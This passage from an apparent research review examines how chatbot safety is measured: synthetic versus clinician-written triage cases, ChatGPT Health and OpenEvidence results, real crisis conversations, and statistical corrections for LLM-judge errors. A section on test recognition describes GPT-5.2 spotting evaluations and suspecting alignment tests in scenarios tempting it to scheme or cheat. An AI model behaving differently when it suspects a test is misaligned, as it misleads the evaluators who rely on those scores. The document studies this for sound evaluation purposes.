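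Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, built BenchMaker, a generator that needs only a short description of what to test. Across 12 models, scores on its questions correlated at 0.967 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a widely used human-made benchmark, and each question cost half a cent. BenchMaker is also designed to produce harder questions. On average, models got 75.9 percent of its hardest MMLU-Pro-style questions wrong, compared with 75.1 percent of the hardest human-made ones. Generated questions therefore don't have to be easy, at least where a question has one correct answer and the generator can estimate difficulty by trying to answer it several times.

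Some of that apparent difficulty may come from wrong answer keys. In a manual check of 80 BenchMaker questions, 6 were faulty: three had the wrong answer marked as correct and three had no correct option. Yuan and colleagues argue that faulty questions don't affect the ranking of two models. If a share *K* of the questions is faulty and both models score equally well on those, then:

true gap = observed gap / (1 − *K*)

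If 7.5 percent of questions are faulty and two models score equally on them (that is, the error is non-differential), an observed gap of 5 points would mean a true gap of 5.4 points in the same direction. But if one model shared all the generator's mistakes and the other shared none, the faulty questions alone would put the first model 7.5 points ahead.

A high correlation also reveals little about rare cases. Suppose experts and a generator each write a test with 950 mild cases and 50 dangerous ones. Four chatbots fail on 30, 80, 130 and 180 of the mild cases, the same numbers in both tests, but the generator's dangerous cases are all overt:

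| Chatbot | Pass rate, expert test | Pass rate, synthetic test | Dangerous cases failed, expert test | Dangerous cases failed, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 97.0% | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| B | 90.5% | 91.9% | 15 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| C | 86.0% | 86.9% | 10 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| D | 81.5% | 81.8% | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The correlation between the two sets of pass rates is above 0.999, and both tests rank the chatbots in the same order. The 950 mild cases almost entirely determine this correlation. But on dangerous cases, chatbot A's failure rate is zero in the synthetic test when it is actually 40 percent, so A looks like the safest chatbot on these cases when it is the least safe.

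Calculating the correlation on dangerous cases alone would remove that problem, but correlation would still ignore the overall level of the scores. In the DROP comparison, the five models ranked in the same order on both versions and their scores had a correlation of 0.94, although every model did far better on the generated questions.

### ChatGPT Health and two missed diagnoses

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known recent safety result from cases written by clinicians. The researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, in January 2026, the month the service launched. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with test results and one with symptoms only, making 60 vignettes. The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down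 the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This gave 16 variants of each vignette, or 960 responses.

The prompt required a short explanation and one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Accuracy on cases with a single correct answer was 35.2 percent for A, 93.0 percent for B, 76.9 percent for C and 48.4 percent for D. Of the 64 responses to emergency cases, 33 (51.6 percent) under-triaged the patient.

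Unlike the psychiatric triage study, in which chatbots were most accurate on emergencies, this is a case of errors gathering at the two ends of the severity scale. But the 64 emergency responses come from only two diagnoses. The supplement also reports four emergencies with unmistakable signs, which the headline figure leaves out:

| Emergency | Missed, with test results | Missed, symptoms only |
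|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Including these four would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17.2 percent. Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The result does support the narrower conclusion that the failures occurred where the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop. For the asthma patient, ChatGPT Health repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although a blood test showed a raised carbon dioxide level, which the researchers regard as a sign of approaching respiratory failure.

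The study also recorded when ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis banner in seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, where the patient had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 variants that described only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added laboratory values and vital signs. Across the three scenarios that combined active suicidal thoughts with a method, it appeared 16 times out of 96.

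### How the answer format changed the result

According to Pulse, a British site for health professionals, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* tested a version of that objection. The researchers gave the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six leading models in four formats. When a model answered in its own words, two judge models converted the answer to a letter. The rates below cover the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes:

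| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 20.8% |

The same six models missed between a sixth and a half of these emergencies, depending on the format. In free text, every miss was an answer that the judges classified as C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours). Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The scale has no level for that advice. A judge that looks only at the main recommendation will call it under-triage, although a patient who follows it may well reach hospital in time.

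This reply corrects an earlier version, which argued that the format caused the failures, not the models' ability. That argument rested partly on an asthma case in which GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers but only 4 of 25 forced choices. On the original vignettes, the format had the opposite effect. The paper now concludes only that the measured rate depends on the format, because the models generated new answers for each format and their actual advice may have changed too.

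The comparison with ChatGPT Health is also loose. The six models ran without the product around them. ChatGPT Health missed only one of the same four basic vignettes, an asthma case. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers didn't accept that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. If either C or D were acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's 51.6 percent would fall to 5 of 32, or 15.6 percent.

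Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave all 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that retrieves medical sources before it answers. It under-triaged 12.5 percent of the emergencies (8 of 64 responses). All the misses were on vignettes without test results, so variants of a single vignette could account for all of them. ChatGPT Health had missed slightly more emergencies with test results than without them.

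OpenEvidence was no better at recognising patients who could stay at home. It recommended more urgent care than needed for 68.0 percent of them, compared with 64.8 percent for ChatGPT Health. It also declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 responses, all for less urgent cases described by symptoms alone. The emergency figure was three-quarters lower for OpenEvidence than for ChatGPT Health, with the same cases and prompt.

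### Why 51.6 and 5.5 percent are not comparable

In the psychiatric triage study, chatbots missed only 5.5 percent of emergencies that a model had written. It would be tempting to conclude that model-written emergencies are easier, as the DROP comparison might suggest. But the two studies differ in almost everything else:

| | ChatGPT Health study | Psychiatric triage study |
|---|---|---|
| Tested system | One consumer product, through its website | 15 chatbots, through a programming interface |
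| Author of the cases | Clinicians | GPT-5.4, with a psychiatrist's approval |
| Emergencies | 4 vignettes about two physical illnesses | 28 psychiatric vignettes |
| Message | A structured list of symptoms and history | A personal account of about 560 words |
| Instructions | One letter, with no questions allowed | A description of psychiatric triage and its four levels |
| Under-triaged | 51.6% | 5.5% |

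Restricting the comparison to psychiatry doesn't help either, because none of the clinician-written psychiatric or suicidal scenarios has D as its only correct answer. The study therefore provides no under-triage rate for clear psychiatric emergencies. For the two psychiatric scenarios with a single correct answer, C in both, ChatGPT Health chose something less urgent in one of 64 responses.

To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would need clinicians and a generator to write cases for the same illnesses and levels of urgency, then test one product on both sets with the same prompt. The format study came closest to this design, because a model had rewritten the clinicians' vignettes in a patient's voice. When answering with a letter, the tested models missed 10 of 48 emergencies in the rewritten vignettes and 8 of 48 in the originals. That difference is negligible, but the rewriting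 model changed only the wording. The clinicians had already chosen the illness, symptoms and degree of danger, and those choices give a generator the most room to make a case too obvious.

Tests made only of opening messages also miss failures that develop over a conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. At each of seven turns, they expressed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt, in their own words. As the conversation went on and clients disclosed more, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking. Because risk and length rose together, the study can't show whether the model was responding to the growing danger or tends to wind up long conversations.

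### Crisis conversations in real use

OpenAI's 2025 estimate for suicidal planning was 0.15 percent of weekly users. It also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent of users and 0.03 percent of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

These numbers come from detection systems that apply OpenAI's written definitions, which the company reviewed with clinicians. OpenAI cautions that the numbers may change materially as its methods improve, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. False alarms raise the estimates and missed cases lower them, so the figures are too uncertain to use as exact weights for a test.

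*Beyond Simulations* compares published tests with 20,000 real conversations from Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the paper's authors work for Slingshot AI, which develops Ash. Ash and six general-purpose models passed nearly every item on two of the published tests, so those tests no longer distinguished between systems. On a third test, Ash gave harmful responses to 0.4 percent of prompts about suicide and self-harm, but to 10.0 percent when the prompt added that the information was for a presentation.

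In the real conversations, a judge model flagged possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians read the flagged conversations that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. They confirmed 80 such cases. Ash had provided crisis resources in 77 of them, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. Because this method would miss any failure in a conversation the judge didn't flag, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the judge's verdicts. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in each.

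The paper correctly concludes that at most 0.50 percent of all conversations contain a missed crisis, but 594 of the 600 conversations involved no suicidal thoughts or self-harm and so could not have contained one. The other six were all successes, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 percent among people who express such thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to find the 299 relevant ones needed to show a failure rate below 1 percent.

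Real users also expressed risk in ways that a generator would be unlikely to produce. One user had agreed on a private code with Ash, in which shapes stood for self-harm or scars and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later mentioned only the shapes and colours, the safety classifier wasn't triggered.

### Test scores and behaviour after release

OpenAI's figures from 2025 allow a rough comparison between improvement on a test and improvement in real use. It tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and also estimated how far undesired responses had fallen in actual traffic:

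| Area | Undesired responses on the test, old and new version | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test overstated the improvement in real use in two areas but came close for suicide and self-harm. That agreement is encouraging, but the real improvement also reflects other safeguards OpenAI introduced at the time, and automated systems scored the test.

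A later comparison is less encouraging. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's standard tests with about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations across four releases. The tests consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For self-harm, the two measures barely moved together:

| Model | Unsafe responses on the difficult prompts | Unsafe self-harm responses per 100,000 in real use |
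|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate fell by 82 percent on the test and by 33 percent in real use. Synthetic text can't explain the gap, because the test prompts came from real users. One possible reason is that developers fix known failures, so results on a test built from old failures improve faster than results elsewhere.

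The figures for real use count all responses, most of which have nothing to do with self-harm, so they don't show how often a suicidal person receives an unsafe one. The GPT-5.4 sample had roughly 700,000 responses, so a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is about 26 flagged responses. A model also judged the real conversations. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 50,000, false alarms would make up about 2 of the 3.7 per 100,000. The sample also excludes Temporary Chats, which some people may prefer for their most private conversations.

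Williams and colleagues propose a different test, which cuts off a real conversation with an older model after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next response. In the 13 cases where the rate of a forbidden kind of content changed by at least half between releases, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. None of the 13 cases concerned self-harm, because its rate never changed that much.

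The method did worse on the categories closest to a mental health crisis. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 5.5 unsafe responses per 100,000 for self-harm (the real figure was 3.7), 3.1 for mental health (really 5.2) and 10.6 for emotional reliance (really 32.1). Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gave a closer prediction in all three categories. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they may be able to fix. Rarity is a harder problem, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

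Outside researchers can try the same method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Whether dangerous scenarios look like tests

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and its score then describes only how it behaves when tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. Responses to the openings of real conversations looked about as natural as real use.

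The model's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The tests covered coding, mathematics, research questions and misaligned behaviour, and none was clinical. A message from a simulated suicidal user would not contain such a file name, so these percentages may not apply to clinical tests.

A model that can recognise a test when asked also may not think about it unprompted. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of the tests that tempted it to scheme or cheat, 0.018 percent of real conversations, and none of the tests of ability. This hints that models are more likely to suspect a test when they could do something seriously wrong than when they are given ordinary tasks. However, the two kinds of test differ in many other ways, and asking the model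 directly can't settle the matter because it recognised nearly all the tests of both kinds.

No one seems to have measured whether this suspicion rises with clinical danger, though there are reasons to expect it to. Simulated patients with severe depression tend to have every symptom at once, and a generator that has to produce a message fitting the label "imminent risk" may put a plan, a method and a deadline into one tidy paragraph. The judge in Anthropic's realism check could also pick out tests by their higher stakes. But some people in real danger write bluntly, and a mild synthetic message can be as polished as a severe one.

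If chatbots recognise synthetic messages more easily in the most dangerous cases and respond more carefully when they do, the test will understate failures most in those cases. A chatbot might also mistake a synthetic message for fiction and respond less carefully, which would make the test overstate failures. A developer with access to real conversations could check whether recognition varies with risk by mixing real and synthetic messages at each risk level and asking the chatbot to identify the synthetic ones. If it identified them more often at imminent risk than at low risk, the developer would have reason to distrust the scores for the most dangerous cases.

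## Correcting a safety score with a sample of expert labels

A developer who distrusts a judge's scores usually has experts label a *calibration sample*, a smaller set of items that the judge also labels. If experts read every reply, the judge would save no work. The developer uses the sample to estimate how often the judge errs, then adjusts the score for the whole test with one of several formulas. Each formula can give the right overall failure rate but a badly wrong rate for the most dangerous cases.

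### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the best-known formula in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For a safety test, it reads:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms the judge would raise if every reply were safe, and dividing by the denominator scales up what remains to make up for misses. In an earlier example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95 marked 5.7 percent of replies unsafe when the true rate was 1 percent. The formula gives (0.057 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.70, which is 1 percent.

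The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and when it is small, dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. The formula can also give a negative rate. For example, a judge with a specificity of 0.98 is expected to flag 2 percent of safe replies by mistake, so if it flags only 1 percent of all replies, the corrected rate is below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets such values to zero.

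The formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration sample as in the cases being corrected. That assumption can fail within a single test.

### Severe and mild cases in one test

Suppose a test has 200 severe cases, of which a chatbot fails 20 percent, and 1,800 mild cases, of which it fails 2 percent. The judge has a specificity of 0.98 on both, but it detects only half of the failures in severe cases and 90 percent of those in mild cases.

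| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| True failures | 40 (20%) | 36 (2%) | 76 (3.8%) |
| Failures the judge flags | 20 | 32.4 | 52.4 |
| False alarms | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.5 |
| Flagged rate | 11.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Corrected with the pooled sensitivity | 14.3% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Corrected within each group | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |

The raw score makes the chatbot look slightly worse than it is overall and much better than it is on severe cases. Over the whole test, the judge catches 52.4 of 76 failures, a pooled sensitivity of about 0.69. Correcting the score with that figure gives exactly the right overall rate, so the developer couldn't tell from that rate that the severe rate is still almost 6 points too low. The pooled correction in effect moves about 11 failures from the severe group to the mild one, which has so many cases that its rate barely changes.

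*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) describes the same kind of cancellation in surveys answered by models, where errors can offset each other in the population average but still distort the differences between groups.

Correcting within each group solves the problem here, but the developer then needs a separate estimate of sensitivity for severe cases, which requires enough expert-confirmed failures among those cases.

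### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, skips sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's flagged rate is from the experts' failure rate on the calibration sample, and subtracts that difference from the flagged rate on the rest of the test:

corrected rate = flagged rate − (judge's rate on the calibration sample − experts' rate on the calibration sample)

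In the example, the judge overestimates the overall rate by an average of 0.74 points (4.54 − 3.80), and subtracting this error gives the right rate. But subtracting 0.74 points from the severe group's rate would lower it from 11.6 to 10.9 percent, further from the true 20 percent. The judge underestimates that group's rate by an average of 8.4 points, so PPI also has to correct each group using its own average error.

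PPI doesn't require the judge to have constant error rates, but the experts' items must be a random sample of the cases being corrected, or be weighted to represent them. Suppose the developer collects extra unsafe replies, so that failures make up half of the calibration sample for severe cases. The judge would flag 26 percent of this sample and the experts 50 percent. PPI would add the 24-point difference to the judge's flagged rate for all severe cases, giving an estimate of 35.6 percent. Rogan–Gladen would still give 20 percent, because adding failures to the sample doesn't by itself change the share of failures that the judge catches.

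Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the share of failures differs between the calibration sample and the test, whereas PPI may not. Fiedler points out that this holds only if the judge's verdict depends solely on whether the reply is truly unsafe. Failures that a developer deliberately provokes may be more blatant than those in the test. The estimated sensitivity would then be too high and the corrected failure rate too low.

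A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

corrected rate = experts' rate + λ × (flagged rate on the other cases − judge's rate on the calibration sample)

When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the expert labels, and when λ is 1, it is ordinary PPI. The best λ is higher when the judge's labels track the experts' more closely, so a poor judge has little influence on the estimate.

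### Which correction is more precise

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard estimator of this kind does better than PPI++ when labels are simply safe or unsafe. Let θ be the true failure rate, *p* the flagged rate, *s* the sensitivity, *c* the specificity, *J* Youden's J, and ρ the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. With *m* randomly chosen expert labels and a very large number of cases that only the judge has labelled, the variances are:

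- expert labels alone: θ(1 − θ) / *m*
- Rogan–Gladen: [θ*s*(1 − *s*) + (1 − θ)*c*(1 − *c*)] / (*mJ*²)
- PPI: [θ(1 − *s*) + (1 − θ)(1 − *c*) − (*p* − θ)²] / *m*
- PPI++: θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²) / *m*

For severe cases with a failure rate of 20 percent, a specificity of 0.98 and 100 expert labels, the standard errors are as follows:

| Method | Judge's sensitivity 0.5 | Judge's sensitivity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
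| Expert labels alone | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.3 points | 2.1 points |
| PPI | 3.3 points | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

With the weaker judge, Rogan–Gladen gives a less precise estimate than the expert labels alone. Plain PPI is also slightly less precise than the expert labels alone on the example's mild cases, where failures are rare and false alarms are about as common as true detections. PPI++ avoids this loss of precision by lowering λ.

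Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons each, and treated a random tenth of each set as the calibration sample. Over 1,000 random splits, Rogan–Gladen's 90 percent intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which is nearly useless on a scale of 0 to 100. PPI's were 35 to 44 points wide, and PPI++'s were 27 to 30. The standard formula would have given an interval about 25 points wide from the 40 to 50 human votes alone, so the judges seem to have added almost nothing. In four of the six combinations of judge and model pair, J was no higher than about 0.3.

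PPI++ is the better default if experts can label a random sample of the tested system's own replies. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the calibration sample and the test have different shares of failures, provided that the judge is accurate and both contain the same kind of failures.

### Bounding the judge's error rates

With few expert labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. If experts confirm six failures and the judge caught three, its true sensitivity could be well above or below 50%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with *constrained maximum likelihood*. Ordinary maximum likelihood looks for the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that makes all the observed labels most probable, including those on cases that only the judge has read. The constrained version does the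 same but keeps the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate within set bounds.

The bounds come from the expert labels. By default, they are 75 percent credible intervals, calculated as if every value had been equally likely beforehand. If three of six failures were caught, sensitivity has to lie between about 0.30 and 0.70. More labeled failures narrow the range, so if 20 of 40 were caught, it has to lie between 0.41 and 0.59.

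Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic online comments and on replies from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to prompts from a safety dataset. It reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) by up to about 9 percent compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A stratified version, which divides the cases into groups by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately, reduced the error by up to about 30 percent, with the largest gains when expert labels were scarce. A 30 percent reduction is useful, but it lowers the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) by only about 16 percent.

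The constrained method gives a biased estimate when its bounds are wrong. In the simplified case that Shen and colleagues analysed, where the judge's error rates are fixed at assumed values, the bias remains however much data the developer collects, so the unconstrained method eventually becomes more accurate. If θ is the failure rate, a mistake in the false alarm rate causes (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as an equal mistake in the sensitivity. That is 4 times as much at a failure rate of 20 percent, and 49 times as much at 2 percent. A developer whose chatbot rarely fails should therefore check the judge's false alarms with particular care, even if missed failures are the main worry.

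### Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot may care less about its exact failure rate than about whether the rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that uses the judge's labels but moves the threshold to allow for the judge's errors. The first step converts the limit on the true failure rate, *L*, into the flagged rate that the judge would report at that limit:

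*L*′ = (1 − *c*) + *J* × *L*

For severe cases and a limit of 25 percent, *L*′ is 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.25, or 14 percent. The second step lowers this threshold to allow for chance, including uncertainty about the judge:

cutoff = *L*′ − 1.645 √( *L*′(1 − *L*′)/*N* + *L*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *L*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ )

Here *N* is the number of cases the judge has labelled, *m*₁ the number of expert-confirmed failures and *m*₀ the number of replies that experts confirmed as safe. The chatbot passes if its flagged rate is below the cutoff. With the factor of 1.645, a chatbot whose true failure rate is at or above the limit has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing.

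Suppose the developer has enlarged the severe group to 2,000 cases, and experts have labelled 100 of them and found 20 failures. The cutoff is 8.9 percent. The judge flags 11.6 percent, so the chatbot doesn't pass, although its true failure rate of 20 percent is below the limit. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 12.7 percent and the chatbot would pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method they tried.

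If the samples matched the true rates exactly, the chatbot would need about 600 expert labels to pass this test, but only about 200 to pass an ordinary test based on expert labels alone. With a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9, about 70 would be enough. Feng and colleagues give a general condition for when the judge helps, based on its error rates, the limit and the true failure rate. Near a limit of 2 percent, even a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98 fails this condition. Raising the specificity to 0.99 would meet it.

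In experiments by Feng and colleagues, tests based on PPI were usually more likely to pass safe systems. They defend their own method as a way to diagnose the judge, since it shows which error rate is limiting the result. They also warn that its approximations may fail when failures are rare or the calibration sample is tiny, which is common for dangerous cases. A developer who tries several judges must choose one using separate data, because choosing whichever judge gives a pass would invalidate the error guarantee.

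### Drawing experts' items from every severity level

All these methods depend on which cases the experts read. A simple random sample of the 2,000 cases would contain few severe ones. A better design samples separately at each severity level and takes a larger share of the severe cases. To estimate the overall rate, the developer then weights each sampled case by 1 divided by its chance of selection, as survey statisticians do.

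Suppose the experts can read 300 items and the developer samples 150 from each group. Each severe case has a 75 percent chance of being sampled and each mild case has a 1 in 12 chance, so a sampled severe item counts as 1.33 cases and a sampled mild item as 12. On average, the experts find 30 severe failures and 3 mild ones. The unweighted failure rate is 33 out of 300, or 11 percent. The weighted rate is (30 × 1.33 + 3 × 12) / 2,000, or 3.8 percent.

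*Neyman allocation* is the classical rule for dividing a fixed number of labels among groups. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) gives this rule for expert labels. Each group's share is proportional to its weight in the final estimate times the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the example, the severe group is a tenth of the test, but its outcomes vary more, so it should get 72 of the 300 labels.

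| How to divide 300 labels | Severe items | Severe failures expected | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, severe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to group size | 30 | 6 | 1.06 points | 7.3 points |
| Neyman allocation | 72 | 14 | 0.96 points | 4.7 points |
| Equal numbers | 150 | 30 | 1.08 points | 3.3 points |

These figures use the expert labels alone and treat the test as a sample of all the cases it could have contained. Neyman allocation estimates the overall rate most precisely because it minimises the variance of that estimate. But equal allocation seems clearly the better choice for a safety test, because it estimates the overall rate almost as precisely as a proportional sample does and more than halves the uncertainty about severe cases.

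Even if the generator mislabelled the severity of some cases used for sampling, the weights still give an unbiased overall rate, because they depend only on each item's chance of selection. But the rate for "severe" cases would apply to those the generator called severe, so experts should record the severity they see as well as whether the reply was safe.

### Why experts must also read replies the judge called safe

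As in the audits of suspicious items, experts who read only the replies that the judge flagged can't find the failures it missed, so they can't estimate its sensitivity. In the severe group, they would read about 23 replies, confirm 20 failures and reject 3 false alarms. Because the judge had flagged all 20 of those failures, its sensitivity would appear to be 100 percent.

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, which occurs when a test's result decides who gets checked. Besides the 20 confirmed failures, there could be anywhere from 0 to 177 more among the other 177 severe replies, so the judge's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. No formula can narrow that range without labels for replies that the judge passed.

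A random sample of the passed replies provides the missing information. If experts read 50 of the 177 and find 6 failures, the judge probably missed about 21 in all, for a sensitivity of about 49 percent. The sample is small, so the 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly 32 to 71 percent. Even so, the developer would learn that the judge misses many severe failures.

This is much harder for the mild cases. The judge passes about 1,732 replies, and fewer than 4 of those are failures. Experts who read 50 of these replies would probably find no failures. They could then rule out only a failure rate above 5.8 percent, or about 100 missed failures, so they could not tell whether the judge's sensitivity was its true 90 percent or as low as 24 percent. Experts would need to read a very large sample of passed replies to measure a judge's sensitivity where failures are rare.

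Afrasyab avoided verification bias in the study of medical chatbots by not looking at any judge's label when choosing the last set of answers to show the physicians.

### Letting the judge guide the sampling

Developers can save expert time by sampling more heavily where the LLM judge is unreliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this saves the most labels over uniform sampling when the judge predicts human ratings well in one part of the test and poorly in another. But developers have to find out where the judge is unreliable, usually before experts have labelled many cases.

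One option is to rely on the judge's confidence. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* uses the judge's probability *q* that an item is positive to estimate the variance of the experts' labels as *q*(1 − *q*). An item scored 0.5 then counts as far more uncertain than one scored 0.02. This works only if the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. In one of the paper's evaluations, people labeled only 77 percent of the items in the judge's highest-scored group positive. If a judge confidently scored a covert message as harmless, this method would steer experts away from the replies they most need to read.

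The alternative is to run a pilot first. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) has people label 10 items in each group, uses those labels to estimate the group's variability, and divides the remaining labels accordingly. It adds half a success and half a failure to each pilot, so that a group with no failures in its pilot doesn't look perfectly uniform. Ten items is still very few. A severe group with a failure rate of 20 percent has an 11 percent chance of showing no failures in the pilot. Its estimated standard deviation would then be 0.21 instead of 0.40, and it would get about half the labels it should, relative to the other groups.

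*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work finding that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than giving every group the same number of labels. It also describes other work that reports severe failures when pilots are sparse. The risk is greatest for rare failures, so a developer is safer setting a minimum number of severe items in advance than basing that number on a pilot.

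Active sampling goes further by updating the selection as labels come in, but it also needs a minimum sampling rate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) keeps a minimum rate of random sampling for every option. That minimum can be lower with a good judge, but only a perfect judge would make it unnecessary. If the chance of selecting a passed reply fell to zero, verification bias would return, because weighting can't correct for items that experts could never have seen.

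### How many confirmed failures are enough

Suppose the true severe failure rate is 20 percent and the developer wants an interval from about 15 to 25 percent. Using expert labels alone, this would require labelling about 246 severe cases, including 49 confirmed failures. If the judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 also labelled a very large number of other severe cases, PPI++ would need 158 expert labels (32 failures) and Rogan–Gladen would need 438 (88 failures). With a sensitivity of 0.9, PPI++ would need 53 expert labels (11 failures) and Rogan–Gladen 67 (13 failures). I would not rely on intervals built from so few failures, since the formulas assume large samples.

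Estimating the judge's sensitivity requires more confirmed failures than estimating the failure rate. If sensitivity is near 0.5, developers need about 96 confirmed failures to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, or 24 to estimate it to within 20. A reasonable target is therefore 30 to 50 confirmed failures among severe cases for a usable estimate of the failure rate, and about 100 for a good estimate of sensitivity.

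At a corrected rate of 50 percent, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would need about 640 calibration labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. Lee and colleagues give a figure of about 200 for the same judge, but the corrected rate in their example is exactly zero, so the interval is narrower because everything below zero is cut off.

They also propose starting with a pilot of about 10 confirmed items of each kind, then dividing the remaining labels between true failures and safe replies, giving more to whichever adds more uncertainty. The best division is nearly even for the severe group but about 23 safe replies per failure for the mild group, where most of the uncertainty is about false alarms. However, nobody knows which replies are failures until experts have read them. In a random sample, experts would read an average of five replies to find one failure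 among severe cases and 50 among mild ones.

### Estimating error rates without expert labels

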